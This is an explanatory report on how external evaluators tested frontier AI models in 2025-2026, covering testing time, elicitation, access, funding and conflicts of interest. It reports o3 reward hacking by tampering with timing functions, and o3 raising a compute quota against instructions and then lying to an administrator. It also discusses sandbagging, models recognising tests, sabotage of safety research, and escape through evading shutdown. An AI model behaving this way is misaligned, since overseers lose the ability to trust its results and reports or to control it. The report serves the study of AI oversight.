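# External AI Evaluators in 2025: Testing Time, Commercial Funding and Legal Rules

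## Who tested AI models from outside the companies in 2025, and how?

An external evaluator is a person or body outside an AI company that tests the company's models or checks its claims about their safety. Some are non-profit research groups, some are businesses, and two of the most important in 2025 were government institutes, one British and one American. Much of their work is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before the public can use it. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who run the model.

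AI companies run tests of this kind themselves, and they usually know their own models better than outsiders do. But they also have products to sell, and they choose which risks to test for, decide what score should worry them and write up the results. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay the British AI Security Institute wrote before it took its present name, lists this conflict of interest first among its reasons for outside testing. Another reason is that government testers can draw on sensitive information about weapons and the people who might want them. The institute thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

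### One evaluation from start to finish

Outside testing of AI models was still new in 2025. In early 2023, OpenAI gave a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, early versions of GPT-4 to test whether the model could gather money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and avoid shutdown. OpenAI reported that the model could not do so in GPT-4's system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI also disclosed that the team did not have the final version and could not train the model further for the tasks.

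By December 2024, two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), were testing AI models. They examined o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Their report describes the testing in enough detail for a reader to follow most of it (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Such a test starts with an agreement. US AISI had signed one with OpenAI that August, and OpenAI was free to refuse. An agreement has to protect both sides, so the British institute gives each company and each exercise a code name and limits information to named lists of staff. In return, it wants guarantees that the company will not log its queries, because a company that kept them could, even by accident, train a later model on them. The institute also does as much as it can before the model arrives. Staff write down the method, the scoring and the expected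 form of the results, and draft the report.

The evaluators then receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training, which may differ from the released version. The o1 checkpoint lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version. It was also bad at using tools and formatting its output.

That second fault was serious, because a language model alone only produces text. To test what it can do on a computer, evaluators put it in a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The scaffold for o1 sent the model a prompt with the task, the available tools and a record of everything so far. It turned the model's reply into a command, ran the command in an isolated virtual environment and added the output to the record. It repeated this cycle until o1 finished or ran out of steps.

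The two institutes ran such tasks in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. For cybersecurity, US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from public hacking competitions in which the player has to find a hidden string of text. Given ten tries at each puzzle, o1 solved 45% of them at least once (a measure known as Pass@10), against 35% for the best comparison model. Its average success rate on a single try was 35%. o1's two rates are close because it solved some puzzles fairly reliably and failed all ten tries on more than half. If every puzzle had been equally hard for it, a 35% chance per try would have made at least one success in ten tries nearly certain (1 − 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.99).

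The ten-point lead is suggestive at best, because the standard error for a score of 18 puzzles out of 40 is about eight points. The institutes computed the standard error as the standard deviation across N tasks divided by √(N − 1). UK AISI gave o1 a different set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On those at the "technical non-expert" level, o1 scored 79%, behind the best comparison model's 90%, and one level up it tied at 46%. The two institutes tested o1 for the same kind of ability but reached different conclusions about whether it was an advance.

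Much of the work was elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Staff first ran the tests on a small development set of tasks and read the results by hand. They changed prompts and added ways for the model to recover from malformed commands, then ran the full set. Some bugs remained, so they went back to the development set, fixed what they could and ran everything again. Cybersecurity specialists from US AISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read transcripts to judge how realistic the puzzles were and where the models were strong or weak.

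The institutes gave OpenAI their first findings before the release and published a joint report afterwards. In other cases, the public learns of an outside test only from a few paragraphs in the company's system card. The institutes warned in the joint report that nobody should take its results as a sign that o1 was "safe or appropriate for release". They had measured some abilities of one version of the model for a limited period, and they left the release decision to OpenAI.

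### Access, and what a low score means

An evaluator with black-box access can only query a model and read its outputs, while one with white-box access can also inspect and alter the model's internals. Much of the access evaluators ask for falls between the two. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute wanted a "helpful only" version of each model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wanted to be able to switch off other safeguards and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples.

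These requests have a purpose, even though the public will never get the helpful-only version. If a model refuses to answer questions about pathogens, its score reflects the refusal, and a user who gets round the refusal can reach an ability that nobody has measured. Users do get round refusals. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle reported in February 2025 that attackers could evade the safeguards of every model the British institute had tested.

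A model that completes a hard task without cheating can do that task, but one that fails may still be capable of it, because the evaluator may have written a poor prompt, provided clumsy tools or stopped too soon. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to find techniques that they had missed, and they had spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. Evaluators who tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score will overestimate the model's ability, so they keep a separate development set.

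Thorough elicitation takes time, so the British institute planned its tests in tiers. Automated question sets and agent tasks come first and take a few days to run. If the results are surprising, staff spend a week or two on prompts and attacks built for that model. In the last tier, which can take several weeks, experts probe the model at length. The institute may also run an "uplift" study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The later tiers don't start if the first one misses a danger, and the institute acknowledged that nobody knows how often the quick tests miss what the longer ones would catch.

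### The evaluators

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, grew out of the team that had tested GPT-4. It measures autonomous abilities, meaning how long and complicated a task a model can complete without human help. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists nine reports for 2025. Six came from partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, from a January report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 to a November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which were not involved in the testing. METR did not need their permission because anyone can download those models. METR takes no payment for its evaluations.

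Apollo Research, in London, tests AI models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's users did not set. In a typical test, an AI agent is working on a task when it finds files showing that its developers want something else. The researchers watch whether it disables its monitoring and whether it lies when they question it afterwards. Irregular, called Pattern Labs until September 2025, specialises in testing cyber abilities and builds simulated targets for models to attack.

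The two government institutes had wider interests than any of these groups and had staff with security clearances. Both changed their names in the first half of 2025.

### From safety to security in Britain

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its mission, set out in the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. In Munich on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

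The government said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in the department would handle those subjects.

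Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, but gave it no power to block a model. He assured the Munich audience that testing was "not a barrier to market access" and added that Britain would share the results with allies but not with the public.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* described these changes as a turn towards the use of AI in defence and national security. That description fits the UK institute's new partners, but it is less accurate about what the institute stopped doing. Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", and the evidence suggests he was mostly right. Bias was not among the four priorities in *Early lessons*, which were misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards. Kyle also kept the least conventional of the earlier concerns, that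 people might lose control of advanced AI, which he called catastrophic. Research on society continued too, and the AI Security Institute later published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people.

### From safety to standards in America

The American institute's new name took longer to settle. In late May, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that the Trump administration was considering that name, and that a draft press release left the institute's duties largely unchanged. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

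Lutnick's reasons were political. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was strange because the Safety Institute's agreements with companies were voluntary, and they stayed that way. At an awards ceremony a week earlier, Lutnick had imagined people asking whether someone had checked a model and whether it was safe, and had then promised "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

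The department gave CAISI six tasks, and the list is more telling than the rhetoric. CAISI was to:

- help write guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries;
- search adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence;
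- coordinate testing with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies;
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and secure US dominance of international standards.

The first two continue the old institute's work, and CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where the institute had been. The comparison with China and the lobbying against foreign rules stand out as new. The o1 test had covered software and AI development, which bears on whether a model could act alone or speed up AI research, but the department did not name this subject among the risks. The words "such as" show that its list was not exhaustive, but unlike Kyle, Lutnick did not explicitly name loss of control.

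Commentators disagreed about how much the US AI Safety Institute had changed when it was renamed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw the new name as a sign of a deeper shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

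Testing during the rest of 2025 supported MacKenzie's view. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how staff from CAISI and the British institute had attacked their safeguards and reported the weaknesses they found. This continued earlier work with the same partners. CAISI's new mandate showed in what else it chose to test. That same month it published tests of DeepSeek's models, which it judged to trail American ones in performance and security, and it checked how far their answers repeated the Chinese government's line. A report like this can serve trade policy even if it is technically sound.

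Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025, its members also dropped "safety" from its name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### Where the two institutes stand in late 2026

Britain has moved its AI Security Institute closer to the prime minister. In July 2026, the government broke up the technology department and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government changes*). In September, the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, the institute's new vice-chair, would also advise the prime minister's new AI Taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute still tests models, and its scientists were evaluating the latest generation in October, after work with developers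 and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

CAISI has had more difficulty. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Axios noted in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that the order does not require companies to share information about their latest models. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

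Trump wants Americans to call AI "super intelligence", a campaign that Hendrix (2026) described in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, and CAISI has been renamed again, as CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This time the change was cosmetic, since the six tasks on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

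Control of the centre is a more serious matter. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. In November, two unnamed former officials said in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the story, the centre has no permanent leader, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. Some observers hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre money and influence, but others fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

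The centre still makes some of its work public. NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. But guidance on testing doesn't replace test results, and on that point Carvao's worry about public accountability seems more justified now than it did in 2025.

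## How much time did evaluators get, and what could their tests show?

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models. METR published its evaluation of both the same day and complained that it had tested them in a "relatively short time", using only simple scaffolds. It expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports the complaint alongside METR's statement that pre-deployment capability testing is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". That objection would apply even if evaluators had more time.

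### What METR found in o3

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that METR worked on the two models for 15 days, testing earlier checkpoints. OpenAI also shared some of its own test results with METR, along with enough background for METR to interpret what it saw.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, had introduced the month before. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing contractors. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

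p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. The model itself may need more or less time, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work alone.

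The method uses three collections of tasks. HCAST covers software engineering, cybersecurity, AI research and general reasoning. RE-Bench has harder AI research problems that require experiments, and SWAA has short software tasks, useful mainly for measuring old models. METR estimated o3's horizon at about an hour and a half and o4-mini's at an hour and a quarter. Both were longer than any other public model's, and longer than METR had projected from the earlier trend.

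METR also caught o3 reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. This happened in about 1% of all attempts, but much more often on some tasks. In one RE-Bench task, which was to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. In some of these, it replaced the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short run time. METR scored successful hacks as zero.

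A model that cheats to raise its score might also sandbag, which means hiding abilities to lower its score. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but warned that the outputs might not reveal it and that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

Other evaluators also tested o3. Apollo gave an o3 agent 100 computing credits, too few for its job, and told it not to change the quota. The agent raised the quota to 500 and, when an administrator asked, claimed to have stayed within the original limit. Pattern Labs found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. A better scaffold might have changed that conclusion by helping o3 solve more challenges, but it would not have changed the fact that Apollo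 had observed the model deceiving an administrator.

### The *Financial Times* report

Five days before o3's release, the *Financial Times* published a broader accusation. Eight unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4's testers had six months, and TechBriefly (2025) reports that they found some of the model's worrying abilities only after two months. It also quotes someone who was testing o3 at the time, who called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

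The newspaper's sources also complained about how OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to testing whether fine-tuning could make its models more useful for misuse such as building biological weapons, but had done this only with older, weaker models. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints and then release a different version.

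OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It pointed out that no standard requires fine-tuning tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

METR's complaint doesn't confirm the newspaper's story, because 15 days is more than the "days" the unnamed testers described. METR and those testers may have had different jobs and different access. GPT-4 is also an unusual baseline. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for it in August 2022, seven months before its release, but METR got only six days with o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024. Both facts come from extracts in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model drew up and its publisher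 spot-checked. So METR, at least, had very short testing windows before o3.

OpenAI's point about automation is fair for known tests. It is a weaker answer to the testers who needed two months to find something in GPT-4, because automated tests find only what someone has already thought to look for.

### How the windows compare

Companies and evaluators have no standard way of reporting testing windows. Some count from first access to release, others count days of work, and many disclose no window. miclchen doesn't list one for the full version of o1, so the table uses o1-preview instead.

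| Model and release | Evaluator | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days of access | miclchen, quoting METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | About a week, on an earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days of work by OpenAI's count, three weeks by METR's | OpenAI; miclchen, quoting METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release | miclchen, quoting METR |
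| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access from seven days before release, on an early snapshot | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks, with a change of checkpoint | METR |

Sources differ slightly on how long evaluators had to test Sonnet 4.5. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) gives one week in the main text and "less than a week" in a footnote. Anthropic's system card, as miclchen quotes it, dates the British institute's access to 22 September, a week before the model's release on the 29th. Both figures can be right, because the institute had to finish before the release for its findings to be of any use to Anthropic. Anthropic called the arrangement "fairly short notice".

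METR's testing time with OpenAI's models grew from February to August, then shrank for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was a smaller step from its predecessor than GPT-5 had been. The four weeks from the first GPT-5 checkpoint to release match the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic's testing windows stayed short. The British institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November and three working days with Opus 4.6 in early 2026. These figures don't show a steady decline, and they can't be combined into a single trend for 2025 because the companies, evaluators and ways of counting differ.

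Evaluators also learned more in some of these testing periods than in others. For GPT-5, METR could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. METR used another AI model to search this text, found many cases of cheating and judged that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging. OpenAI also answered a written "assurance checklist" about whether METR's measurements might be misleading, and confirmed that its internal results didn't contradict METR's. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the evaluation "a big step forward". METR would probably have learned less about sandbagging from an extra week with o3's outputs alone than it did from this evaluation.

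### What a short window costs

Charnock and colleagues argue that with one to three weeks, evaluators can run public benchmarks, try basic prompts and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests for the specific model, build a scaffold that suits it or re-run the tests that failed. Apollo had this problem with Opus 4.6, receiving a first checkpoint twelve days before release and a second two days later. It expected that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop, and it declined to give any formal assessment.

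Evaluators who lack time to diagnose failures may not notice that a score understates what the model can do. In a hypothetical example, a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, and 42 of its 60 failures (70%) come from fixable faults in the setup, such as a missing tool or an ambiguous instruction. If the model would pass all 42 after repairs, its true score is 82.

That is the maximum, and the actual score would probably be lower. The model passed 40 of the 58 tasks that worked properly, or 69%. At the same rate, it would pass about 29 of the repaired tasks, for a score of 69. Either way, an evaluator who reports 40 understates the model's ability and can't tell by how much without reading the failures.

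When METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024, it could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities in the time available. This was partly because many of the models' failures still looked fixable after METR had improved its scaffold.

The evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5.1 for programming, allows a better estimate of the effect. METR had its agent attempt 170 tasks and estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. Staff then read many of the failed runs, mostly from an earlier checkpoint, and identified seven faulty tasks. Without those tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. Removing them also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, so the relative difference between the two models stayed about the same.

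Cheating affected the estimate about as much. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible reward hacks, and METR's staff confirmed 14 and scored them as failures. If METR had counted successful hacks as real successes and also dropped the faulty tasks, its estimate would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double the headline figure. METR thought even that level of capability was far from dangerous. It also warned that reviewing only the failures is biased, because an evaluator who never checks the successes for faults will mostly find reasons to raise the score.

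METR's staff barely had time for this work. METR received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the later one was final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. OpenAI's assurance in April that its checkpoints were nearly identical to its final models would not have helped METR here, because the suspected bug was in the checkpoint OpenAI had called final.

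### The case for short windows

Companies have reasons besides avoiding scrutiny to keep testing windows short. A long test can delay a release, and staff must supervise the evaluators' access and answer their questions throughout. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the results apply to a version nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues accept these points but still think longer tests give better evidence.

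Their comparison assumes that the number of evaluation staff stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. A company could instead pay for a larger team to supply some of those hours, or an evaluator could prepare more in advance, as the British institute does. But extra staff can't help much with work that has to happen in sequence, such as seeing how the model fails before repairing the scaffold.

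The worry that models change during testing seems to me a stronger objection to a single late testing window than to a long one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max changed within two weeks while METR was testing it. For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave outside testers successive snapshots starting in early March 2024, about ten weeks before the release. Evaluators with such access can build and debug their tests on an early version, then spend the last days checking whether the results still hold.

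### What more time would not fix

Some models can tell when they are being tested, and this evaluation awareness may change how they behave. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests as tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". In one test, an automated auditor tried to get the model to agree with the auditor's politics, and Sonnet 4.5 replied that it thought it was being tested and would prefer honesty about what was happening.

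Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo measured low rates of deception in the same model but could not rule out that they were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Running the same tests for another month would have given Apollo a more precise rate but would not have resolved this doubt. Extra time helps only if evaluators use it to build tests that a model can't tell from real work.

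The British institute tested whether models, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It also examined whether the models could distinguish tests from real use and whether they tended to do so. A model that never mentions a test may still be able to recognise one, so its silence is weak evidence that it mistook the test for real use.

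METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise a METR task. To look for sandbagging, it examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, and it found none. But reasoning text is good evidence only if the company hasn't trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. OpenAI told METR that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR wrote, "We have not independently verified these statements", and assumed that they were true. Written answers can't replace access to the training records, but they are useful because they commit the company to specific claims that later evidence could contradict.

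The same evaluation covered only two ways AI might escape human control: speeding up AI research more than tenfold, and surviving independently by acquiring resources and evading shutdown. METR did not assess the model's alignment, or its usefulness for making weapons or manipulating people. It had examined whether GPT-5 might sabotage OpenAI, but left this out for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly because a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the company.

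Even within its scope, METR's estimate was imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and much of that uncertainty came from the choice of tasks. To narrow the interval, METR needs more tasks, especially long ones, which it can build between model releases. More time with the model wouldn't help much.

Test scores can also overstate what a model does in practice. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer over their work when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Partly for this reason, METR treated its benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability. Artificial tasks can inflate estimates that short tests have pushed too low, and nobody knows how closely the two errors cancel for a given model.

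*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an outside assessment deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The paper calls level 1 "the peak of current practices in AI" and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At level 2, its near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At level 3 they would rely even less on the company's word, and at level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company.

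Brundage and colleagues think neither of the top two levels is technically or organisationally feasible yet. The co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo, though not every co-author endorses every claim. On their scale, a company could have given METR the full 20 business days with every model in 2025 and still have been at level 1, because METR would have had to take the company's answers on trust.

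## Who paid the evaluators, and who controlled what they published?

METR had to trust much of what OpenAI told it, and the public has to trust METR. How much trust an evaluator deserves depends partly on who funds it. Pattern Labs, Apollo Research and METR all tested o3 in April 2025, and each funded its staff differently.

### Investors, clients and donors

Pattern Labs renamed itself Irregular in September 2025 and announced $80 million in funding led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint. In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, the company also reported "millions in annual revenue already". The $450 million valuation reported in the press came from an unnamed source and isn't in Irregular's announcement.

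Irregular tests models' cyber abilities and how well they withstand attacks, and it designs defences. OpenAI cited Irregular's tests in the system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Irregular wrote a white paper with Anthropic on running models confidentially, Google DeepMind's researchers used its testing platform, and the UK government works with it on vetting models' cyber abilities. The announcement doesn't include what any of these organisations pays Irregular.

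Apollo charges for its work too, and in November 2025 it published some of the rules it follows. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argued that evaluators deserve fair pay and said that it generally asks clients for the market rate. It set itself four rules:

- Apollo refuses work if its pay depends on the outcome.
- Apollo takes no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, apart from the evaluation contracts themselves.
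- Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of the evaluation of that organisation.
- Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

At the time, Apollo was a fiscally sponsored non-profit, meaning an established charity handled its money and lent it legal status. Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. Such a company can have shareholders and make a profit, but its directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose. Apollo expected demand for its work to outgrow what a non-profit could supply. The new company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm.

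Apollo also raised a seed round, an early sale of shares, led by the investment firm 50Y. The money is for a product team, which started with software for monitoring AI coding agents. Donors still support Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

To keep investors from changing its purpose, Apollo reserved the third seat on its board as a "mission seat", and will reserve the sixth if the board grows that large. The directors in these seats must be independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the first mission director. The board had three seats in January, so the other two directors could outvote him unless he has a veto, which Apollo's announcement doesn't mention. On a board of six, mission directors would still hold only two seats.

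METR is funded mostly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and the British AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the pieces of text that companies count to measure and price the use of their models.

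METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier fundraising post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Several companies gave METR free access for research even when it wasn't evaluating their models. METR was also open to donations from the companies' employees, as long as senior decision-makers were excluded and the donations made up less than half of its funding. It no longer accepts donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

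METR does accept free tokens from AI companies. In the hostile essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) correctly points out that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so the free supply is worth a lot of money. But METR can't pay salaries with tokens. If a company cut off the supply, METR's staff would keep their jobs but lose much of what they need to do them. METR therefore depends on AI companies more for access than for income.

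### How payment could bend a test

Companies can influence a paid evaluator without asking for a softer report. A company decides which outsiders to invite and what they will examine, then agrees a fee with each evaluator it hires. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated outside assessments of autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. If an evaluator finds something embarrassing, a company can pay the full fee and then hire someone else for the next model without giving a reason. The evaluator's staff can foresee this while writing their report, and so can rival evaluators who want the contract.

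*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives push results in management's favour. It also describes how Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company and ignored signs of fraud. An evaluator faces a similar conflict when it also sells other things to the companies it tests, because it could lose a software customer as well as a testing contract after a harsh report.

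Irregular both tests models and builds defences. Apollo offers its monitoring software first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, including some developers whose models it evaluates. These commercial interests could bias an evaluator for or against the company it tests. For example, an evaluator that sells monitoring software could gain from finding that a company's own monitoring is poor. None of this is evidence that Irregular or Apollo has ever slanted a finding.

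METR takes no fee, which removes some of the pressure on it, but the company still decides whether to give it access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an early account of its position, explains that METR had no formal arrangements committing companies to provide access.

### Do the safeguards work?

Evaluators have a good case for charging. Donations are unpredictable, and Barnes wrote that METR's fundraising limited its recruiting because it competes for staff with AI companies that pay very high salaries. Apollo also cited scale in its case for becoming a company. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) adds that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that an outside group can gather those skills and spread the cost of its research over several developers. Similarly, companies in other industries routinely pay the auditors who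 check their accounts.

These are good reasons for someone to pay evaluators well. They don't explain why the tested company should choose who gets the money.

Under Apollo's rule against pay that depends on results, a client can't withhold the fee because it dislikes the findings, but it can decline to sign another contract. Apollo also bans grants and investments from clients. The published wording seems to allow Apollo to sell them software, since a sale is neither a grant nor an investment.

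The recusal rule applies to an employee who owns shares in OpenAI, for example, but doesn't address Apollo's own shareholders' interest in keeping OpenAI as a customer. The promise not to misrepresent results covers every kind of pressure, but outsiders usually can't check whether Apollo has kept it. Apollo wrote these rules eight weeks before it announced the product team and published only some details of its policy, so it may have stricter, unpublished rules. Irregular's announcement contains no rules of this kind.

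METR promises to reduce its conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Gyges quotes one such disclosure, that some METR staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that METR works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Readers can take these ties into account and discount a report, but they can't work out from the disclosure how much to discount it.

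### Who else could pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Top companies' such spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. The smallest of these contributions would match the yearly budget of the American government's testing centre.

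An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors who work with only one AI company would have to rotate after a set period, and they would have a protected way to report interference. An evaluator could publish a harsh report without losing its income, as long as the fund's managers supported it. But the plan is voluntary, and a company that disliked the fund's choice could still delay access. The fund would also need a rule about evaluators who sell products to developers, because the qualifications Koivula and Tlaie suggest, such as experience in attacking models and good internal security, wouldn't exclude them.

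Brundage and colleagues, who devised the assurance levels, devote an appendix to the risks of "auditee pays" models and the alternatives to them. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want:

- mandatory disclosure of financial relationships;
- standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor;
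- cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction;
- a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that polices the auditors of American public companies.

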